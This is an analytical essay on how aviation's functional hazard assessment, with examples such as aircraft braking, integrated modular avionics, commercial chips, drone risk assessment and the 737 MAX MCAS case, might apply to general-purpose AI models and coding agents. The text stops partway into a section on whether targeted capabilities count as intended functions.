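# Functional hazard assessment from aviation and AI models without a defined intended function

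## How aircraft makers find hazards from functions before design begins

Makers of civil aircraft begin their safety analysis with functional hazard assessment (FHA). Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, work out how each function could fail, and grade each failure by the harm it could do. They can do this for the aircraft as a whole before anyone has chosen the parts. The grades determine how rare each failure has to be and how much scrutiny the equipment gets during development. Defence and other safety-critical industries use versions of the same method.

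An FHA starts from a list of functions, so someone must be able to state what the equipment is for. The purpose of an aircraft is rarely in doubt. Developers of general-purpose AI models have no such list, although they do train for particular abilities, such as writing software. Whether these training aims could replace a function list depends on what information an FHA takes from the list.

In the United States, the main guidance is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It describes one acceptable way, though not the only one, to comply with the binding rule, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for transport airplanes. SAE International, an engineering standards body, gives fuller procedures in *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), a revision of a document first issued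 in 1996. According to ARP4761A, the processes may also be used in many applications besides civil aircraft. It leaves security threats out of scope, and the FAA likewise excludes sabotage from the outside events that engineers must consider. An FHA therefore addresses accidental hazards and is of little use against deliberate attacks.

### Functions, failures and severity

The FAA uses "function" in its dictionary sense, with no technical definition. For an FHA, an intended function is what the makers mean a piece of equipment to do, stated so that one can tell when the equipment is not doing it, such as "slow the aircraft on the ground". A failure is an occurrence after which a component or system "no longer functions as intended". This includes loss, such as brakes that do nothing, and malfunction, such as brakes that clamp when nobody has touched the pedals. The FAA classes mistakes by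 designers, pilots or mechanics as errors, which can cause failures but are not failures themselves.

A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people, and that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. Its description includes the phase of flight, adverse operating or weather conditions, and outside events. For example, a burst hydraulic line is a failure, while touching down on a short wet runway with no means of stopping is a failure condition. Assessors grade the condition in the FHA because many failures can lead to it.

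The FAA uses five severity classes and ties each to a permitted probability.

| Severity class | Typical effects | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
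| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Engineers calculate the average probability per flight hour by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, they expect the condition never to happen in service.

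The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, the British Civil Aviation Authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and put roughly a tenth of them down to the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check it against one total proved impractical, so the British authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

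10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of one hundred was an assumption, and the result is a risk budget, which the FAA does not treat as a forecast of accident rates. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is also not conclusive if experience shows that the condition can occur.

Also, a single failure must not lead to a catastrophic failure condition, however low the failure rate. Two failures that engineers cannot show to be independent count as one, so two brake channels that draw on the same power supply are not redundant. The FAA allows a few exceptions. An applicant may argue, without using probabilistic methods, that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not happen. Applicants also do not have to assume a single failure in combination with operating or weather conditions that are extremely remote, and the FAA may accept other justified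 cases one by one.

Engineers once found design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but this is often impossible for a system with complex functions because nobody can enumerate all the states it might enter. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, to an adequate level of confidence. The worse the effects of a malfunction or loss, the more rigorous this work and the deeper the safety analysis must be. For minor conditions, the FHA and an appraisal of the design and installation are normally enough, but most hazardous and catastrophic conditions need a detailed analysis, which usually combines judgement and calculation.

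Complex internals do not by themselves prevent an FHA. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push an aircraft down near the ground. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. This is an encouraging precedent for running an FHA on a neural network, but it depends on the function being narrow enough to limit the ways it can fail.

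### The steps, and the example of braking

Standards describe the steps of an FHA more readily than they show anyone taking them. Wasson, Neogi and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility*, a NASA report, did the exercise from a blank sheet for a hypothetical electric air taxi and kept a record of it, false starts included. They took a core list of functions common to all aircraft, adapted it to the air taxi, and split each function at least two levels down. They divided the flight into eight phases, because the same failure can be harmless in one phase and deadly in another. The analysis then goes function by function:

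1. Consider how the function can fail: it may be absent, late or wrong.
2. Define the state in which that leaves the aircraft.
3. Trace the possible consequences.
4. Assign a severity class.
5. Where the risk is above the programme's threshold, propose a design change, which becomes a new safety requirement.

The work loops back on itself, since a consequence at step 3 often reveals a function that was missing from the list.

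Six people with different technical and regulatory backgrounds went through more than twenty source documents and negotiated over several meetings before they settled on four top-level functions: aviate, navigate, communicate and transport. They considered a fifth, "manage systems", and dropped it. Wasson and colleagues hold that there is no single correct way to divide up an aircraft's functions. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, another NASA paper, add that the list often varies with the expert who draws it up, and that ARP4761A gives very little detail on how to identify functions. Even in aviation, then, an FHA starts from a list that depends on judgement, so an AI developer's function list would not be disqualified merely because experts could have drawn it up differently.

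The usual teaching example is braking. SAE International's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* follows the function "Decelerate Aircraft On Ground" through the development of a hypothetical aircraft, the S18. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* gives a short version, taken from the earlier edition of SAE's guidelines. Slowing the aircraft is part of a top-level function, controlling it on the ground. It matters during taxi, landing and rejected take-off, when the crew abandons a take-off and stops on the runway. The Ministry grades total loss of the slowing function as follows:

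| Total loss of deceleration | Phase | Effect | Severity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | Landing or rejected take-off | The aircraft runs off the end at high speed | Catastrophic |
| Without a warning | Taxi | Low-speed contact with a terminal, vehicle or other aircraft | Major |
| With a warning | Landing | The crew picks a more suitable airport, alerts the emergency services and prepares the occupants for an overrun | Hazardous |
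| With a warning | Taxi | The crew steers clear of obstacles | No safety effect |

(The Ministry's own sheet labels all four rows "unannunciated", meaning that the crew gets no warning. In the last two this must be a slip, because a crew that diverts to a longer runway knows that its brakes have gone.)

The brakes have failed completely in every row. The grade ranges from catastrophic to no safety effect depending on when the loss happens and whether the crew knows, so the warning is itself a safety function. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition, major unless the applicant can show otherwise, and wants engineers to assess false alarms too. Suppose total loss of braking occurs at the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and the brakes and warning fail independently. The unannounced loss then stays within 10⁻⁹ per flight hour only if the warning is missing in no more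 than one loss in a hundred. The FAA sets a tighter limit of one in a thousand on a warning fault that could go unnoticed for more than one flight and leave the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe.

Partial loss is harder to grade, and the UK Ministry of Defence lists it without giving it a severity class. Under the FAA's definitions, a slight loss with plenty of runway left would be minor, while a loss large enough to send the aircraft off the end at speed belongs in the same class as total loss. A separate FAA rule covers single failures that only lengthen the stopping distance, and it caps that distance at twice the normal one. Partial loss can also affect one side of the aircraft more than the other. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, points out that failures of the wheel brakes or nose-wheel steering can make the crew lose directional control, so that the aircraft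 runs off the side of the runway. The severity class for such excursions is disputed. Some manufacturers have objected that one approach is excessive and could force unnecessary design changes, given how few excursions system failures have caused in the past.

The remaining case is uncommanded operation, in which a function acts without a command. For example, the brakes might come on by themselves during the take-off run, a hazard that an engineer who thinks only about brake failure will miss. This is dangerous after V1, the speed past which the crew is committed to taking off, because there may be no room left to stop and braking can keep the aircraft from reaching flying speed. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, quotes a typical requirement that uncommanded braking of all wheels after V1 must have a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight.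 Averaged over a five-hour flight, that equals the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Under the 2024 circular, applicants can no longer average a risk over the whole flight if it exists only in one phase. They must divide the per-flight figure by one hour, whatever the length of the flight, which here gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That exceeds the limit by more than the factor of three that the FAA normally tolerates. Leveson cites the requirement as an example of an approach she thinks is too narrow because it treats safety as a matter of component reliability.

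### Where the assessment sits in the sequence

Aircraft makers carry out FHAs at two levels. The aircraft-level FHA comes first and covers functions of the whole aircraft, such as slowing down on the ground. Once engineers have assigned these functions to systems, they carry out an FHA for each system. They also carry out preliminary safety assessments to examine whether the proposed architecture can meet the targets, with the help of fault trees (diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures behind it). After the detailed design, engineers use system safety assessments to verify that each finished system meets its requirements, and an aircraft safety assessment to combine the results for the whole aircraft. They draw the sequence as a V, with the early assessments down the left side and verification up the right. They revise the FHA as the design develops.

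Mbaye and colleagues list three uses for the results of a functional hazard assessment. The results provide the top-level safety requirements, identify the hazards that later assessments examine, and determine how critical each function is and therefore how rigorously it must be tested and verified. An omission at this stage therefore affects all the later ones, and a team can end up thoroughly verifying a system against the wrong requirements.

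Only the aircraft-level FHA comes strictly before design. The FAA notes that failure conditions at this level do not depend on how engineers implement the functions or arrange the systems. A crew that cannot slow down on the runway faces the same danger whether the brakes are hydraulic or electric. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system*, compared five wheel brake architectures for SAE's hypothetical aircraft. All five serve the same function, so its unannounced total loss on landing is catastrophic for each of them, and engineers can use that severity grade to choose between designs. A system-level FHA examines how the systems carry out the functions, so it has to wait until there is some architecture.

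### What an FHA needs from a function statement

The way the steps in the guidance use a function statement implies four conditions that the statement has to meet, although the guidance contains no explicit test for a good one.

1. Someone can write it before design. Otherwise the severity classes arrive too late to shape the architecture or to set the rigour of development, and the assessment becomes a commentary on something already built.

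2. It says what correct operation is. Loss, partial loss and uncommanded operation are all departures from a standard. "Slow the aircraft on the ground when the crew commands it" supplies one: given a pedal position and a speed, engineers can say whether the brakes are doing their job.

3. Its operating conditions are bounded, so that engineers can judge severity. Applicants work with the operating envelope in the aircraft's flight manual and with outside conditions up to limits that certification standards set. The FAA even publishes probabilities that they may use without further justification: a rejected take-off happens on about 1.5 flights in 10,000, and one near V1 on about 7 in a million. Without such bounds the grades drift. Mbaye and colleagues give the example of an unmanned aircraft on disaster relief, whose loss may be far more serious over a city than over open country.

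4. Whatever the equipment can do that matters to safety traces to a listed function, or another analysis catches it. A pressure bottle that bursts may take no function away from its system and still kill a mechanic. So the FAA has applicants look separately at hazards in the equipment itself, such as fire, explosion and toxic gas, at the way neighbouring installations can damage one another, and at outside threats such as bird strikes.

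An analyst can fall short of the fourth condition without noticing. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that hazard identification may be incomplete if the system description omits subsidiary or non-obvious functions, and that analysis by function is poor at finding hazards that come from components or their location. Aviation manages despite this because a brake can only grip, slip, leak, overheat or seize, and a century of service experience covers most of these behaviours. Even so, some equipment does not fit the normal FHA route. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) consider the standard process limited for modern software-intensive aircraft and apply a rival method, STPA, to the same brake example. STPA starts from losses and control actions.

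### Frontier models and agentic coding

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The relevant ones here are large language models, which developers build in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of writing and code. In post-training, the developer trains the same network further on worked examples, people's preferences between answers, or tasks that a computer can grade, such as a code change that must pass a set of tests.

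A targeted capability is an ability that the developer aims to produce in this training. A prominent example is agentic coding, where the model does software work by planning, editing files and running commands over many steps. Older tools only suggested the next line of code. A coding agent is the model together with the tools and access to someone's files and systems that it needs for this work.

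"Before design" is less clear-cut for such a model than for a brake. A developer can set "agentic coding" as a goal before post-training, or even before pretraining, and choose data to suit, but pretraining serves no single function. The network that enters post-training already has a wide range of abilities that nobody specified, and the developer discovers them largely by testing. The developer chooses data and rewards, and the behaviour results from training, whereas a brake designer chooses parts for what they do. A coding agent adds a later stage that is more like ordinary engineering, in which someone decides which files, commands and accounts the model may access.

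In 2026 there have been calls to oversee AI the way authorities oversee aviation. Aviation oversight takes its severity classes, probability targets and levels of rigour from function statements, so applying it to frontier models will require an equivalent statement or another starting point.

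## What aviation does when a function is not fixed in advance

Aviation authorities approve some equipment that does not fit the usual process of listing functions and classifying the severity of their failures. In some cases nobody can bound the conditions of use. In others a supplier finishes the equipment before anyone has decided what it will do on an aircraft. The authorities then relax one of the four conditions on a function statement and require something else in its place. Whether this would work for a general-purpose AI model depends on what someone would need to know to meet the substitute requirement.

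### Equipment outside the normal assessment

Evacuation slides and emergency lights have clear functions, but so many factors can lead to an evacuation that the FAA considers its probability impossible to determine. The agency also has not been able to define scenarios in which an applicant could show compliance. It therefore exempts certain failures of this equipment from the severity and probability requirements, and instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

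For slides, the airworthiness standards require five consecutive deployments without a failure at each exit. This is weak evidence of reliability, because equipment that failed 45% of the time would still pass about once in twenty attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, five successes rule out only failure rates above about 45%, so no such test could support a figure like 10⁻⁷. Here, prescribed features and a fixed test replace the condition on bounded operating conditions. The FAA adds that it has traditionally found this approach acceptable, which is a reasonable argument for slides and lights, given their long service record, but a weaker one for a new technology.

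The FAA treats single brake failures in much the same way. It exempts those that only lengthen the stopping distance, mainly because the cap of twice the normal distance already limits their effect. It adds that these failures can happen in such varied circumstances that any structured estimate of their outcome or frequency would be indeterminate. But if a burst hydraulic line also affects the ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift after landing, the applicant has to assess that failure in the normal way.

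The FAA makes a different concession for convenience equipment, such as seat-back screens and in-flight telephones. Applicants do not have to show that it works, only that, working or not, it does not disturb the equipment that matters or endanger anyone through fire, explosion or high voltage. The FAA relies on this isolation instead of a standard of correct operation. It expects normal installation practice to make the isolation obvious enough for a fairly simple qualitative evaluation. If the isolation depends on complex means, or the possible effects are in doubt, the applicant may need a formal analysis or a design change.

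Isolation can fail even when the function is trivial. Swissair Flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after an onboard fire, killing 229 people. Canadian investigators found arcing damage on a power cable for the in-flight entertainment system in the area where the fire most likely began, though they could not establish that this arc came first.

A coding agent would rarely qualify for the same concession, because its users give it access to files and commands so that it can change other systems. An agent isolated from all important systems would be of little use to them. The concession would suit a model that only answers questions in a separate window, provided that nobody acts on the answers without checking them.

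The FAA's separate analysis of hazards in the equipment itself, such as a pressure bottle that could burst, covers normal operation as well as failure, because a battery can overheat nearby structure while working normally. Applicants identify ways to limit the harm, such as containment, venting, pressure relief or a warning, and the tests that would show these work. This analysis drops the requirement that everything relevant to safety be traced to a listed function. It uses an inventory of energy and dangerous substances, which engineers can draw up from the parts list. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent would probably be a list of the accounts, files and commands it can reach, which someone could write without knowing everything the model is able to do.

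### Computing platforms that come before their functions

In older aircraft, each electronic function usually had its own box. Integrated modular avionics (IMA) replaces many of these boxes with shared computers that each run programs for several aircraft functions. The main standard for such systems is DO-297, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2005. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent ED-124 in 2007. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) accepts the standard with some additions. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) also builds on it, and a draft revision, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, closely follows AMC 20-170.

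One reading of the standard would force developers to work from the top down, validating the requirements for aircraft functions before those for the hardware and operating software. EASA considers this too strict. It lets a developer build the platform on assumptions about its intended use, without considering the final aircraft functions. The work then proceeds in four tasks:

1. The platform developer builds the shared resources and the mechanisms that keep programs apart, and documents them for users.
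2. The supplier of each program establishes what resources it uses and verifies that it respects the platform's limits.
3. An integrator verifies that the whole set of programs respects those limits and that the configuration of the platform is right.
4. The aircraft maker installs the system, much as it would any other.

The limits in the second and third tasks are called the usage domain, which EASA defines as an exhaustive list of the conditions, such as configuration settings and usage rules, that a user must respect. If the user does so, the platform will continue to meet its functional, performance and safety requirements.

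Robust partitioning must protect programs on a shared computer from one another in all circumstances, including hardware failures, design errors and anomalous behaviour by a program. EASA's main concern is that a fault in the shared computer can disable several functions at once, or spread from one to the next. Developers therefore have to show that the functions are as independent as they would be in separate boxes. They can then rely on what DO-297 calls composability, meaning that adding a program does not invalidate what has already been verified about the existing programs.

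EASA can authorise a platform on its own, before it has any aircraft functions. The authorisation covers the first task and does not show that the platform is suitable for a particular aircraft. The company installing it remains responsible for using it within its limits, and for disabling unused functions or otherwise ensuring they do not interfere.

The platform approach relaxes the condition that a function statement exists before design. At first, the usage domain and partitioning make up for the missing statement. Each hosted function still gets its own statement and severity class later, so the approach only postpones the functional hazard assessment. Until then, a developer who does not know the functions has to guess how severe their failures could be. If the guess is too low, the platform will not have had enough scrutiny for the functions that someone wants to run on it.

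Frontier models resemble these platforms in that developers train them before anyone knows all the products that other companies will build on them. A developer could therefore leave hazard assessment to the makers of particular products, each with a defined use. But an IMA developer specifies the services its platform provides and can list all the conditions under which they hold. No developer has such a list for a language model, and a single neural network has no partitions between its uses. For a coding agent, any partition would have to sit outside the model, in the software that controls which files and commands the agent can access.

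### Commercial chips and their unused functions

Aircraft makers also use commercial chips developed for cars, telephones or consumer electronics. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) describes how an applicant can show that such a chip is acceptable. The requirements vary with the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to D, for functions whose failure would be minor.

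An applicant who uses a commercial chip usually has no access to its design data, and the manufacturer did not develop it to aviation standards. Checking has become harder as manufacturers put more functions on one chip, because engineers can no longer test the connections between functions that used to be in separate components. The FAA counts a chip as complex if it has interacting elements, many modes and configurable functions, or if it does advanced processing, as a multicore processor does. Applicants must include functions they do not intend to use when they judge whether a chip is complex. The FAA accepts that verifying every possible configuration of a complex chip is impractical and that identifying all of its potential failures is difficult.

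So the applicant defines a specific use for the chip and assures that use. The applicant lists which functions the equipment will use and which it will not, along with the settings, timing and other constraints on the used ones. The applicant then identifies how the used functions can fail and feeds the results into the system safety assessment. For levels A and B, the applicant must also show that the unused functions do not compromise the used ones. The FAA recommends deactivating the unused functions where an effective means exists, and verifying that the deactivation works. It also wants a safeguard against accidental changes to critical settings, because one altered setting could cause unintended behaviour.

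Some of the evidence comes from outside the project, such as the manufacturer's published list of known errors. The applicant has to study this list and deal with the errors that affect the intended use. For levels A and B, the applicant also has to consider a chip's maturity when selecting it. The FAA holds that the risk of anomalous behaviour falls as a chip becomes widely used and its manufacturer documents its errors and reports them to users.

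This procedure relaxes the condition that everything relevant to safety traces to a listed function. The chip can do many things that no aircraft function needs, and the applicant has to show only that those things don't interfere with the functions the aircraft uses. The procedure is the closest precedent in aviation for treating a targeted capability as an intended function. By analogy, agentic coding would be the used function of a frontier model, and its other abilities would be unused functions.

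The precedent depends on features of chips that models lack. A chip's manufacturer publishes a data sheet listing its functions, and each function occupies circuits that a setting can often switch off. A model's developer discovers many of its abilities by testing, and the same network weights contribute to many of them. Coding also draws on general abilities, such as reading instructions and planning, that the model uses for other tasks. Developers often replace a model within months, which leaves little time to build up a service record that could show maturity.

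### Behaviour that no requirement asked for

In December 2015 the FAA sponsored a workshop to generalise its assurance objectives for software, hardware and systems into a few basic properties. The working group that grew out of it settled on three, the Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA report, explains them:

- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is a correct and complete account of what the stakeholders need, including what safety and regulation demand.
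- Correctness: the product does what the record describes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. Innocuity therefore permits surplus behaviour and requires applicants to assess it.

The supplier of a hypothetical brake controller reused software from an earlier product, including a self-test that briefly applies each brake. The new aircraft's requirements do not include a self-test. The controller can still have the property of intent, because the record correctly and completely describes the braking that the aircraft needs. It can also have correctness, because it brakes as the record describes. An engineer checking for innocuity must find the self-test and determine what it could do. If it can activate during the take-off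 run, it can cause uncommanded braking after V1, which the safety assessment allows only at a very low probability. The self-test then compromises the assessment, and the controller fails the innocuity check.

The supplier can fix this by deleting the self-test, by showing that the controller cannot start it above walking pace, or by adding it to the record with a limit on when it may run. Once the self-test is in the record, the other two properties apply to it as they do to any other intended behaviour. Someone must discover the self-test before the supplier can do any of these, and the definition of innocuity does not include a method for finding surplus behaviour.

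The engineer could make this judgement only because a functional hazard assessment had already graded uncommanded braking. Holloway lists defined failure conditions, a recorded safety assessment and assigned assurance levels among the things that must exist before anyone can show that a product has the properties. Innocuity therefore replaces the condition on tracing behaviour to listed functions, but the other three conditions still apply. Applicants may also assume, without justifying it, that the stakeholders know enough to express what they want. This assumption is harmless for brakes, but whether it holds for an AI model with open-ended uses is the question in dispute.

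Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* summarises published case studies that apply the properties to machine learning. In one, a neural network monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The analysts could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they were unsure how representative the data were, but they did establish innocuity. That result is easier to accept for a battery monitor than for software that issues commands. In another case study, of a network that detects objects around a vehicle or aircraft, applying the properties showed that the network's operating domain was difficult to specify. A third, of a network that imitates an already validated table of collision-avoidance manoeuvres, combined formal verification with safeguards that act during operation.

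Daw and Holloway advocate the approach, and these are case studies rather than approvals of aircraft. Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient for approval. Still, the case studies suggest that a safety argument can succeed for a component with poorly specified behaviour if the surrounding system limits what the component can affect.

### Operational design domains and machine learning

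An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The term comes from automated driving, where a maker might limit a system to motorways in dry weather. An ODD is more important for machine learning than for conventional software because engineers cannot read a neural network's rules. They have to infer its behaviour from data, which support conclusions only about the conditions they represent.

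Suppose a network has to find the runway in camera images as an aircraft approaches to land. Engineers start with the function the landing system needs from it. They describe the operating domain using measurable quantities, such as distance, approach angle, visibility, time of day and type of runway marking. They collect training and test images that cover these ranges, including unusual combinations, and measure the network's errors across the domain. Finally, they add a monitor that rejects images from outside that domain. One case study that Daw and Holloway report, on a vision-based landing aid, used the Overarching Properties to organise evidence about training data quality, performance, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

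EASA adopted this way of working in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper covers AI that assists a person or works in a team with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Applicants describe the function, users and ODD, carry out a safety assessment, and then use what EASA calls learning assurance to control the data and training. In November 2025 EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, as a step towards turning this material into formal specifications and guidance that fit the EU's AI Act.

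SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. It adds a layer for machine-learning components to the existing development process, and each component gets its requirements and domain from the system above it. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and does not give applicants a way to show compliance. It distinguishes models that are fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses.

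*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an undated trade article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the FAA and EASA are still developing their guidance and are adapting existing safety principles instead of replacing them. The article predicts that manufacturers will first seek certification for narrowly defined applications. The regulators' documents are written for models with an assigned function in a particular system, and none of them explains how to approve a general-purpose language model.

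Machine-learning guidance relaxes the condition on correct operation. Nobody can write down exactly which pixels make a runway, so labelled data and measured error rates partly replace a written specification. In return, the guidance is stricter about the condition on bounded operation, because this evidence applies only within the operational design domain (ODD). Some researchers have proposed ODDs for language models, but it is hard to describe "any request in writing" using measurable ranges like visibility or approach angle.

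In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that careful training and testing can provide the confidence that critical systems need. They think it is infeasible at present to understand a network's internal workings well enough, and would trust the network as little as possible, using simpler components, some of them conventionally engineered, to check its behaviour while it runs. They compare this with earlier methods for using commercial software of uncertain origin in critical applications. Checks that have to perceive their surroundings also place some trust in AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider very narrow domains, or micro-ODDs, as a way to reduce it.

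Their approach still requires a statement of what correct behaviour is. Bloomfield and Rushby note that tolerating faults depends on well-defined safety or security requirements, because otherwise a system cannot detect that it has entered an error state. For example, a guard on a coding agent could block commands that delete files outside a project folder, since someone can define that boundary, but it could block harmful code in general only if someone had defined harmful code in a form the guard could check.

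### Drone approvals that start from the operation

The same small drone can inspect a pipeline in a desert or film a street festival. Its functions hardly differ between the two, but the danger to people does. For operations of this kind the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, a group of aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA accepts SORA as a way for operators to show that a proposed flight is safe enough. The main steps are:

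1. The operator describes the intended operation, including where the drone will fly and how.
2. The operator finds a ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the density of people below. Measures that reduce the harm from a crash can lower the class.
3. The operator finds an air risk class from the likelihood of meeting other aircraft in that airspace.
4. The two classes together give one of six assurance levels.
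5. The level determines how strong the evidence has to be for a set of safety objectives on subjects such as the drone's design, maintenance and crew training.

The operator also has to show that the drone will stay within the planned area, with stronger containment if that area is next to crowds or busy airspace.

SORA treats many different failures as causes of a single event, an operation that is out of control, and grades that event by where it would happen, instead of listing the drone's functions and grading the loss of each. This reduces the need for a standard of correct operation for every function. The analysis relies instead on a detailed description of the operation, so it rests on the condition that operation is bounded. A drone on disaster relief, the case that Mbaye and colleagues use to show how severity grades drift, would receive different classes over a city and over open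 country.

SORA works because the harm from a falling drone depends mostly on its size, its speed and who is underneath. There is no equally simple measure of the harm a software agent can do. The access a user grants an agent might partly serve as one, since an agent that can alter only a test copy of a program can do less damage than one that controls a live payment system. SORA also has an upper limit on ground risk. An operation that exceeds it even after mitigation moves to the certified category, whose approval process is closer to that for crewed aircraft.

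### The function that grew on the 737 MAX

Boeing defined the function of its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) at the start but changed it during development. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and this affected its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

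The original version of MCAS was for steep turns at high speed. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight, removing the acceleration condition and raising the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabiliser's full nose-down travel. MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from one sensor at a time, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it.

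Boeing's functional hazard assessment graded uncommanded operation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. For these grades, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it within about four seconds, either with the normal controls or by following the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it reviewed the assessment and kept the grade at major. If the grade had been catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have applied, and MCAS would not have complied because it could act on one faulty sensor.

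Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false angle-of-attack reading repeatedly activated MCAS.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions in a September 2019 report. Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a bad sensor, including warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and a control column that shakes to warn of a stall. The crews in the accidents faced all of these at once. The Board recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider the combined effect of alerts wherever its safety assessments relied on pilots responding promptly and correctly.

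A month later the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported on how the FAA had certified the flight controls. The panel found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in its certification documents. Separate groups had received information about it in fragments, which made it difficult for anyone to recognise what the changes implied. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, the agency would probably have given this new use of the stabiliser special scrutiny.

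In the 737 MAX case, nobody deliberately relaxed any of the four conditions. The function and its limits were stated before design. Later changes took the equipment beyond the description used for the first severity grades, so the condition on bounded operation no longer held in the form the assessors had first examined. Boeing's review could have restored that condition, but it kept the old assumption about pilots. Bloomfield and Rushby count the 737 MAX among system failures, which often arise when components meet their own requirements but interact in unanticipated ways, sometimes after one component has failed.

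The MCAS case is relevant to AI models whose developers extend a targeted capability step by step. "Agentic coding" can describe both a model that edits one file for a user to review and a model that runs commands on live systems for hours. An assessor who applied the first model's severity grades to the second, assuming that users would still catch mistakes in time, would repeat the reasoning that failed for MCAS.

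After the accidents, Congress directed the FAA to put more emphasis on how applicants document failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 circular. An applicant whose analysis relies on crew action now has to verify that the system provides the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If specialists conclude that a crew cannot carry out the necessary actions satisfactorily, the applicant has to change the tasks or the system.

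## Arguments for and against treating a targeted capability as an intended function

A developer who trains a model to repair faulty software also trains it to find faults, and a model that finds faults can help someone break into the software. Finding faults is an ability the model has, while repairing them is closer to a function because the developer wants the model to do it.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of capabilities from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which defines them as the range of tasks or functions a system can perform and how proficiently it can perform them. This definition doesn't mention purpose. The word "targeted" adds the developer's purpose, but often only in the sense that the developer wants higher proficiency. If a model completes 80% of a set of coding tasks, its developer may count the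 capability as a success, but if coding were an intended function, the other 20% would be failures, and someone would have to work out what harm each kind of failure could do.

### Whether anything counts as a failure

The FAA's definition of a failure includes the words "as intended." One objection is that a general-purpose model has no intended function, so nothing it does can be a failure and an FHA has nothing to grade.

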